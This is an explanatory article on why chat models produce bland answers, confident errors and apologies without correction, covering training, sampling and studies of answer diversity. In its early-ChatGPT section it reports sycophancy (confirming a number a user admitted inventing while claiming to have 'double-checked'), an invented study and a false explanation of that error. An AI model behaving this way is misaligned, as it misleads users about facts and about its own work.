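# Why chat models are bland, confidently wrong, and apologise without correcting their errors

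## How does a chat model produce an answer, and what are the three faults?

A chat model is a computer program that holds conversations with people in ordinary language. ChatGPT is the best known; others include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a free trial on 30 November 2022, and Communications of the ACM later reported that more than a million people had tried it within days. Users soon complained of three faults. Many answers were fluent but generic. Some were false, with nothing in the wording to warn the reader. When a user objected to an error, the model sometimes apologised without correcting it. Users of later chat models have continued to make the same complaints.

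### Tokens and the base model

A language model handles text as a string of tokens. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token can be a word, part of a word, a character or a byte, and for Claude it averages about 3.5 characters of English. The model has a fixed list of possible tokens. Given any text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.9 and "a" might get 0.03, with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest.

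The computation runs through a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Developers find good weights by trial and correction. They feed the network real text, compare its predictions with the token that actually came next, and calculate a penalty, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the real token. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. An algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and covers billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts.

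The result is a base model. It can continue almost any kind of text, but Anthropic notes that such models are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Given a single exam question, a base model may well continue with more questions, because exam papers usually list one question after another.

### Post-training

Post-training is everything that developers do to the weights after this point, and it turns the base model into a chat model. According to OpenAI's launch post for the first ChatGPT, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to imitate these conversations. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, is still next-token prediction, but on a much narrower range of text.

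The next stage was preference training, in which trainers ranked several alternative versions of a message the model had written from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any reply a score that estimates the trainers' judgement. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. OpenAI ran several rounds of this process, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later alternative, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Developers can also replace some of the human raters with AI raters.

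Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths problems and computer code, where a program can check the answer and the result does not depend on a rater's taste. Much of the progress in recent years has come from reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the final answer. The model generates these steps token by token, like the rest of its output.

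A model is only one part of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. When ChatGPT searches the web, it adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model generates its reply from that input.

### Sampling, temperature and calibration

To write a reply, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end of the reply. This process is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get a different answer each time.

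A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token *i* the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that three tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At a temperature of $T = 1$ they keep those values. At $T = 0.5$ they become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02, so the model nearly always picks the first token. At $T = 2$ they become roughly 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, so it picks the other two almost half the time. As $T$ approaches zero the software picks the most probable token every time, though Anthropic warns that even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee the same output for the same input. Programmers used to adjust the temperature freely, but some models no longer let them. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a page of documentation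 for web developers, reports that the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject any request that sets a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting.

A token's probability can differ greatly from the probability that a statement is true, though the two are easily confused. "Paris", "the city of Paris" and "Paris, of course" all express the same belief, but the model spreads its probability across them, so each wording can have a low probability even when the answer is correct. A model can also give a high probability to a word that reads smoothly in an entirely false sentence.

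Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If 70% of the answers that a model gives with 70% confidence are right, the model is well calibrated at that level. If only 50% are right, it is overconfident. Perfect calibration means that P(correct | stated confidence = *c*) = *c* for every *c*. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that gets one in ten questions about Finnish tax law right and puts its confidence at 10% is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless. Such a model could also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

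### What a conversation leaves behind

A chat model generates each reply from its context, which is the text of the conversation so far and any instructions, documents or search results that the product adds. Each reply then becomes part of the context for the next one, but the conversation does not change the model's weights. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory and distinguishes it from the model's training data.

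Programmers who connect to a model directly can see this plainly. By default Anthropic's servers keep nothing between requests, so the programmer's software sends the full conversation every time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. The earlier replies in it need not even come from Claude. A programmer can write them by hand, and the model will continue the conversation from there. (Anthropic is testing an option that stores the conversation on its own servers for a few minutes, which saves sending it again.)

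A chat model may end a reply with "I will be more careful with dates from now on." That sentence becomes part of the context, where it can influence later replies in the same conversation, as any other sentence can. It doesn't change the model's weights, and a new chat starts without it. The sentence may be lost even sooner, because a context has a maximum length and some chat products drop the oldest messages when a conversation exceeds it.

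Memory features are the exception. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT can save details a user asks it to keep and can draw on past chats. If it has stored a note such as "wants sources for every date", a later reply can take account of it. The note is added to the model's context and does not change its weights. The feature does not keep everything, and users can switch it off. OpenAI may separately use chats from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user has turned that setting off. That training happens later, on OpenAI's schedule, and a promise in a chat does not trigger it.

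### The three faults

A **bland** answer is fluent and on topic but contains so little specific to the request that it would suit many others equally well. For example, a user asks for a wedding toast to a brother who keeps bees and once missed his own birthday party to catch a swarm, and the model answers, "Here's to love, laughter and a lifetime of happiness together."

An answer's length doesn't determine whether it is bland. "London" is a complete answer to a question about the capital of the United Kingdom, while six paragraphs of advice on "finding your passion" can be bland throughout. Some blandness is visible only when many answers are compared. If a thousand people ask for a short story and most of them get one about a lighthouse keeper, each story may be decent, but the model's output diversity (how much its answers differ when many people give it the same prompt) is low. Users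 should want low diversity when a question has one right answer.

**Confident error.** This is a false statement made without any sign of doubt. Much of the literature calls it a hallucination. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened to the public. The model answers: "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899." (It opened in 1889.)

If the model had replied "I think 1899, but check this", the answer would have been just as wrong, but it would not have been a confident error. The definition depends only on the answer's wording and the facts. Lying also requires knowing that the statement is false and making it in order to deceive. Calling a confident error a lie is therefore a further claim about what happened inside the model, which the answer's wording cannot settle.

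**Apology without correction** happens after pushback, when the user says the answer is wrong, with or without giving a reason. The model apologises, then repeats the error or makes another. In the last example, the user replies that 1899 is not right, and the model answers, "I apologise for the mistake. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887."

An apology alone is little evidence of the fault, because a good reply can open with the same words. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) lists typical apologies from ChatGPT, several of which are followed immediately by a proper correction, for instance of a miscalculated average. A reply can also apologise and rightly maintain its claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) give the example "I apologize, the capital of the UK is in fact London" in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*. They therefore record the apology separately from whether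 the reply maintains, softens, abandons or replaces the claim. Identifying the fault also requires knowing whether the first answer was true.

| First answer | What follows the apology | Name |
|---|---|---|
| False | The same false claim | Apology without correction |
| False | A different false claim | Apology without correction |
| False | The true answer | Correction |
| False | No claim; the reply withdraws the first one | Retraction |
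| True | The same true claim | Polite defence |
| True | A false claim that suits the user | Sycophancy |

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy. Alnasser and colleagues illustrate it with the same question. When the user says that "London" is completely false, the model apologises and gives Edinburgh as the capital instead.

### The record of the first weeks

OpenAI's launch post said that the conversational format made it possible for ChatGPT to "admit its mistakes". It also listed limitations, including "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", excessive length and overused phrases. Reviews in December 2022 mostly agreed about both the ability and the limitations. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a notice in an AI newsletter, admired the detail and coherence of the writing and asked what to call a model's apologies for its misbehaviour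 if not "personality", but added that ChatGPT freely mixed facts with nonsense. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* found it often shockingly accurate and at other times "loudly and confidently wrong". Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers. Its moderators worried mainly that the answers were often incorrect but "typically look like they might be good", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT banned on Q&A site over ‘substantially harmful’ answers* (2022).

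On its first day, ChatGPT was already apologising without correcting its errors. Thomas Woodside's *Did ChatGPT just gaslight me?* (2022) reproduces a conversation that began with a request for a beetroot drink. ChatGPT suggested a margarita, then offered a version without alcohol that replaced the tequila with orange juice, saying the two were similarly sweet. A few questions later it said tequila is not typically sweet. When Woodside pointed out the contradiction, ChatGPT apologised for having been "unclear" but kept both statements. It then claimed that tequila has a relatively high sugar content. When Woodside objected that it has none, ChatGPT agreed and repeated the claim in the same reply. A reader commented that many websites do describe tequila as sweet, so the statement about sweetness is arguable, but the claim about sugar content is false.

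Three weeks later, Vipul got a similar result with arithmetic in *To err is neural*. ChatGPT said that 1 is not a positive integer, then said two questions later that it is. When confronted with the contradiction, it apologised "for the confusion" and said that 1 is a positive integer in general but had not been one in the context of prime numbers.

These are single conversations, and people post the ones that went wrong, so they show that the behaviour occurred but not how often. An undated thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Correction mistake*, also shows that the faults can occur together. A user disputed the number of face emojis in a standard list. ChatGPT changed its answer from 100 to 104 and then to 105, following the user's figures and saying more than once that it had "double-checked". The user then admitted making up the last number, but ChatGPT continued to confirm 105. When the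 user proposed 200, 107 and then 106, it apologised each time and confirmed 105 again.

The best-documented early case is in *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023). Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, had studied the link between social media and scientific citations since graduate school. After a colleague's test produced "generic, hedged, inoffensive output", Davis tried more contentious questions. ChatGPT answered correctly and well when asked whether childhood vaccines cause autism. Davis then asked whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles. ChatGPT answered that they can, and cited a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in which tweeted articles had on average 9% more citations. Davis had never heard of the study and could not find it in twenty minutes of searching. An editor at the association's magazine, *Science*, did not know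 of it either.

When asked for the source, ChatGPT replied, "I apologize, I made a mistake", and said it could find no such study. This counts as a retraction in the table, because ChatGPT withdrew the false claim. Davis then asked how the mistake had happened. ChatGPT apologised again and said its training data ended in 2021. That explanation fails, because missing the latest research might make an answer out of date but can't account for a study that never existed.

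Davis first considered calling the invented study "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech that is indifferent to whether it is true, but then argued that ChatGPT's admission had made it a lie. This argument is doubtful because ChatGPT generated the admission in response to a pointed question about the source, so the admission is poor evidence of what the model had represented as true one reply earlier. Several readers made a related point below the article, including Teresa Kubacka, who wrote that ChatGPT has no notion of truth and so cannot lie. Davis thanked her and concluded that a program that makes no mistakes in the human sense should not apologise for them either.

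## How bland are the answers, and how is blandness measured?

A user who calls a chat model bland may have noticed any of three things. The model may give almost the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. Models from rival companies may give almost the same answer as one another. A single answer, like the toast to the beekeeping brother, may be full of stock wording that would suit many other requests. Researchers measure these separately because one can occur without the others. If one model always names the oak as an example of a tree and another always names the yew, each model is completely repetitive, but their answers never match. A model can also open every email with the same five words and then fill the rest with specific detail.

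### Counting one-word answers

One-word answers are the easiest to compare because two words either match or they don't. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", eight times each. The models came from more than twenty developers and ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, "hammer" 95% of the time for a tool, and "rose" 92% of the time for a flower. These three categories were extreme cases. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. Even when the prompt was only to pick a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

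Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' answers. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up 4 of 828 vegetable answers. In most categories, the one-word limit doesn't cause the agreement either. When Parikh dropped the limit and took the first answer in each reply, oak's share was still 95%. Famous names are an exception, because the limit favours people known by a single word. The models' usual painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

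Models that avoid the obvious answer mostly pick the same second choice. Mustard made up 91% of the condiment answers that were not ketchup. Asking for something unusual also produces little variety. In an earlier round with 44 models, the prompt "Name an unusual fruit" produced durian 44% of the time and rambutan 34%.

People also say "oak" more often than "hornbeam", so it takes a comparison to know how much of this is peculiar to models. That comparison needs a number for how widely a group's answers spread. A plain count of distinct answers is a poor choice, because an answer that one model gave once counts as much as an answer that nearly all of them gave. The effective number of answers corrects for this. If answer *i* has share $p_i$ of the total, the effective number is

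$$N = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The quantity in brackets is the entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how unpredictable the next answer is. Suppose ten models each name a tree. If all ten name different trees, *N* is 10. If five say oak and five say pine, *N* is 2. If eight say oak, one says pine and one says willow, *N* is about 1.9. An effective number near 2 can therefore mean either two equally popular answers or one dominant answer and a few rare ones, so one has to look at the shares to tell which.

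To compare the models with people, Parikh used psychologists' records of the first example people gave for each of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 36% of people's first responses and 69% of the models' answers. For trees, 31% of people said oak. In the 14 categories with full human data, and with one vote for each model, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. The models rarely gave some ordinary answers, such as orange, which was the first fruit for 14% of people but appeared only 3 times in the models' 828 answers. People were clearly more uniform than the models only for countries, where 66% of people named the United States and the models named it twice in 820 answers.

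The comparison is loose. The people were American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could, and only each person's first answer counts here. But a broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

Newer models are not reliably more varied. Parikh scored each model by how surprising its answers were compared with the other models' answers. An answer that makes up half of the other models' replies scores about 1 bit, and one that makes up an eighth scores about 3 bits. Average scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Within the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, later releases tended to be more conventional. Claude models also became more conventional up to the Opus 4 releases, after which some became less so (Sonnet 5.5 scored 1.98) and others stayed near the bottom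 of the range (Opus 5.5 scored 1.35). The overall trend across the major families disappeared when Parikh compared small and large models separately. Models also tended to give more conventional answers when they reasoned first. The 25 models that let users switch reasoning off averaged 1.54 bits in their normal setting and 2.10 without reasoning.

### Comparing longer answers

One word is a long way from a story or a page of advice. Longer answers almost never match exactly, so researchers compare them with an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure treats two lists as arrows starting from the same point and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

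$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is also 0. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction.

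Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used this measure to compare models' answers to 100 open-ended queries from real users. Each query had many acceptable answers, and each model answered it 50 times. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. The researchers also pooled 25 models' answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike, which came from about eight different models on average. They called this combination of repetition within models and similarity between them the "Artificial Hivemind", and warned that years of exposure to such text could make people's own thinking more alike.

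Whether a similarity of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. The original comparison was with answers to unrelated queries, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that. A blurb for an invented religion has no topic or vocabulary in common with an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen, but two answers to the same query share a topic, a language and usually a format, even when their ideas are quite different.

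Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar two answers to the same query are when they express different ideas. They sorted answers shared by the original team into ideas in two ways. A clustering algorithm grouped the answers' embeddings, and, separately, Claude Fable 5 read the answers and assigned each to one core idea. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, so a score above 0.8 is weak evidence that two answers make the same point.

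Part of the effect remained under this stricter test. Even when Jiang and colleagues used min-p sampling, a way of drawing tokens designed to increase variety, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The count of eight models is harder to interpret. The 50 most similar answers would all come from one model if the 25 models were completely distinct, and from about 22 models if their answers were completely interchangeable. Nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who think independently.

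### The river of time

The two teams disagree most sharply about a single prompt, a request for a metaphor about time. The first version of the study by Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers of 25 models "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues put nearly the same prompt to 15 mostly newer models, 50 times each, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. A sculptor followed with 18.4%, a pickpocket with 16.4% and the weaver with 13.6%, and after those came a long tail of fires, trains, glaciers, candles and rarer comparisons. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.)

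Across all the metaphors, the effective number was 6.23. This overstates how inventive the models were, because many of the less common metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several for the user to choose from. Among the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor, the effective number fell to 1.86 and the river's share rose to 85.1%. As with the eight oaks, one pine and one willow, the effective number is close to 2 even though there is no second cluster.

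The original team's data show the same pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of that team's answers, from 43 models, and found a river in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The reanalysis therefore refutes the description of two clusters, but it also shows that the answers are more uniform than originally claimed. A user who asks for one metaphor about time will very probably get a river. But time had the least variety within a single model's answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and the Internet.

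Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version of their study on 6 October 2026, a few weeks after the reanalysis. The first version described "two primary clusters", the river and the weaver. The revision calls the weaver cluster "a secondary one", which is closer to the labels but still overstates weaving, found in only 3.3% of the answers. The abstract still calls the effect "pronounced" and describes it as a long-term safety risk. The revision leaves the cause open, with pre-training data, alignment and memorisation among the candidates.

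The first version had gone further on remedies, concluding that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level" because min-p sampling had left most of the repetition in place. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method does not rule out other easy fixes, especially as the human tests published by min-p's inventors show no gain in variety from it. They tried rewording the prompt instead. One prompt told the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to guess what most language models would produce and then do something else. With these two prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% of classifiable answers to about 35%.

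Rewording makes the texts differ more from one another, but the evidence that it produces more ideas is weak. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance, and the labelling model could not assign a single idea to 39% to 45% of the reworded answers, up from 20% before rewording. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not test whether the reworded answers were good.

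### How alike are people's answers?

The metaphor of time as a river goes back at least to Heraclitus. If 80% of people would also say "river", the models are only doing what people do. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of models' answers, but no answers written by people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and discarded them.

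An earlier study does include people, but on narrower tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard tests of creativity. They had to list unusual uses for everyday objects such as a fork, write a chain of up to 20 associations from a starting word such as "candle", and name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The answers are short lists, so shared habits of phrasing can do little to inflate their similarity. Individually, the models did as well as the people or better, but different models' answers were much more alike than different people's, even when the comparison included only one model from each family. Instructing the models to be more creative narrowed this gap slightly.

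*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to supplying the missing comparison, because its prompts are ordinary chat requests. The researchers took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations in which volunteers wrote both the prompts and the answers. Each prompt had about three human answers. The researchers then collected 50 answers per prompt from each of 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

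Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for two answers from different people. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because it sets one model's repeated answers against answers from several people. Davey and colleagues defend it by arguing that most people hear from many others but consult the same model each time. Comparing different models with different people is fairer and gives a smaller gap, 0.750 against 0.657. That gap appears in 12 of the 13 languages, but in Basque people's answers were more alike than the models' answers.

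Length could distort these figures, because the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and people's averaged 585. Davey and colleagues checked this by cutting every answer to its first 500 characters. With a second embedding model, the gap between one model's repeated answers and people's answers fell only from 0.143 to 0.134. A cruder measure, which counts shared four-character sequences instead of using embeddings, also showed a gap in every language. But they ran these checks only on repeated answers from a single model, so the even-handed comparison between models and people still relies on one embedding model and on answers of very different lengths.

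All the figures below come from the same embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The prompts differ from study to study, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Two answers to compare | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Two people, same prompt | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Model answers with different ideas, same prompt | 0.70 to 0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
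| Two different models, same prompt | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Two different models, same prompt | 0.71 to 0.82 | Jiang and colleagues |
| One model twice, same prompt | 0.81 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| One model twice, same prompt | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Roughly speaking, two people's answers to the same prompt differ at least as much as two model answers with different ideas. Answers from two models tend to be a little more similar than that, and one model's repeated answers are clearly more similar. This fits the pattern in the one-word answers and the creativity tests, so it is fairly safe to say that models are more alike than people are. The size of the difference for everyday requests is much less certain. Three human answers per prompt are enough to estimate average similarity but far too few to show how many people would choose the river. Davey and colleagues also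 tested no proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

Low similarity between answers can also result from incoherent text. In the multilingual study, the smallest models produced incoherent answers in languages such as Japanese and Basque, and such answers score as very diverse when compared using an embedding model. The better a model translated into a language, the more it repeated itself in that language relative to people. This association held after Davey and colleagues removed the cases where a model often failed to answer in the right language, but they don't claim that competence causes the repetition.

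### Stock wording within a single text

Similarity between answers does not show whether one answer, read alone, is generic, because fifty nearly identical answers might all be excellent. Many readers now call generic machine-made writing "slop". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts in fields such as journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what they meant by the word, then sorted the replies into three themes and seven faults.

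| Theme | Fault | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Information utility | Density | Little content for the length |
| | Relevance | Material that does not bear on the task |
| Information quality | Factuality | Errors and invented claims |
| | Bias | Opinion where it does not belong, or none where the text needs it |
| Style quality | Structure | Repetition and formulaic sentence patterns |
| | Coherence | Poor organisation |
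| | Tone | Stiff, wordy or needlessly complex language |

Slop is broader than blandness because it also includes false statements. Low information density and formulaic structure come closest to what users mean when they call answers generic.

Shaib and colleagues then had three professional copy-editors read news articles, some by people and some by models, and short answers to search queries. The editors judged whether each text as a whole was slop, then marked the faulty passages. They hardly agreed on the overall verdict. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the three pairs of editors scored between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is much rarer than the other, but a statistic that allows for this still gave only 0.07 to 0.21. The editors agreed much more on which passages were faulty. Between 64% and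 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with a passage another had marked. They seem to have noticed many of the same weaknesses but disagreed about how many of them make a text slop.

The faults that best predicted a slop verdict also depended on the text's purpose. In news articles, they included poor coherence, thin content and the wrong tone. In the short answers, which averaged about 55 words, the best predictors were factual errors and bad structure.

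Language models were poor substitutes for the editors. Using the same guide, GPT-5, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 labelled 3% to 8% of the texts slop, while the editors labelled about a third. This suggests that the three models were much more lenient, but it is only weak evidence about how well models judge writing, because the editors disagreed among themselves and no judge could have matched them all.

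Another approach is to leave verdicts aside and count features that anyone can check. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, did this for 18 models on 112 writing tasks, with up to ten answers per task. They work at Slashy, a company in San Francisco. The tasks were emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat messages, such as declining a discount or reporting a delay. The score combines four measures:

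- how far the answers overrun the length that the task specifies (35% of the score);
- how often a model's answers to one task open with the same five words (30%);
- how uniform the paragraph lengths are in comparison with human writing (20%);
- how often 17 stock constructions appear in comparison with human writing (15%).

The score for openings, for example, measures how often a model starts its answers with the same five words, not how much stock wording each answer contains. A model gets 100 if all ten answers share an opening and 0 if no two do. If five of the ten share one, the formula takes that share, 0.5, subtracts 0.1 (because even a unique opening is one answer in ten) and divides by 0.9, giving 0.44, or a score of 44. This score has the most influence on the ranking because the models differ most on it, from 25 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 91 for Mistral Large.

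Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the lowest overall score, 21.1, and Mistral Large the highest, 40.6. The order in between is mostly noise. Roongta and colleagues recalculated the ranking on 500 random resamples of the tasks, and Mistral Large was the only model whose place was certain. They also varied the weights of the four measures at random 500 times, and no version reproduced the full order.

The ranking also changes with the kind of writing. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored best on emails and workplace chat but badly on social posts, where Claude Haiku 4.5 was best. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on essays. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 18.9 on essays and 39.3 on emails. Comparing scores across kinds of writing requires some caution, because the measure of paragraph lengths separates the models only in emails. Still, a user choosing a model for essays would learn little from its overall rank.

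Two outside checks failed to confirm the ranking. Roongta and colleagues ran a website where visitors saw two answers to the same task and picked the sloppier one. The correlation between these votes and the scores was close to zero, but with only 18 models, the true correlation could be moderately positive or negative. They also sent 18 of the texts to Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing, which rated them all 100% AI-generated. Those ratings may be correct, but because they are identical, they can't separate fresh texts from stale ones.

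In all four kinds of writing, the typical model used "delve" and "tapestry", two popular signs of machine prose, no more often than people did in collections of emails, blogs, tweets and chat messages from before ChatGPT. The em dash was the only construction that every model overused in all four. Every model used it at least twelve times as often as the highest human rate, although the age of the human texts and the way people typed them may explain part of the difference. The models' vocabulary was also more varied than that of the human collections in every comparison, including emails, where the texts were of similar length. Varied vocabulary did not prevent repetition, as Mistral Large was about average for vocabulary but repeated its openings more than any other model.

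## Why does chat training make answers more alike?

Chat models usually give much less varied answers than the base models they come from. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) asked the base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B the same 200 questions, ten times each, from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. It then grouped each version's ten answers to a question by shared wording. The base model's answers formed 9.26 groups on average, and the chat model's formed 3.58. All ten of the chat model's answers fell into one group on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

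Some of that loss may be harmless, since these questions have right answers and the clusters depend on wording. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) used tasks without right answers. Ten open models simulated groups of people choosing a colour to go with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", or deciding whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Models with preference training mostly showed as much variety as their counterparts without it, or less, though some Gemma models showed more. But nearly all the models, with or without preference training, showed less variety than people, so post-training can explain only part of the gap.

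Researchers call the narrowing mode collapse, and they disagree about which part of post-training causes it.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute this similarity to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text over equally good but less familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge text that is easy to read as truer and better. A rater who sees two equally good jokes may slightly prefer the one that sounds more like other jokes. Zhang and colleagues argue that preference training turns this slight preference into a strong one.

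Their argument needs a measure of familiarity. They use the probability that the base model gives to an answer, because the base model learned from a vast amount of ordinary text. If *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the base model's probability for it, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The first term is the answer's true quality. α measures how strongly raters favour familiar text, and is zero if they have no bias towards it. The last term is noise that affects all answers to a prompt equally, so it cancels when those answers are compared.

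Preference training looks for new probabilities, π, that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if the new model's probabilities are the same as the base model's, and it grows as they move apart. The number β sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

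At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total. This means that $r(x,y) - \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for the new probabilities gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Now put the biased reward into this formula. The familiarity term becomes $\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$, which is just $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already there gives

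$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones, even when the answers are equally good. Suppose that a base model tells three jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, that raters like the jokes equally, and that α is twice β, so γ = 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing these by their sum, 0.16, gives about 78%, 17% and 5%. The effective number of jokes falls from 2.8 to 1.9.

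This is mathematically the same as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ, but applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. Training builds the low temperature into the weights, so a programmer cannot simply turn it back up as they could a sampling setting.

### How strong is the bias?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. In these pairs, the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 when they measured typicality with the base model Llama 3.1 405B, and at 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 in both cases, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage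 points greater if it was more typical than the other answer by one standard deviation of the difference, compared with being less typical by the same amount.

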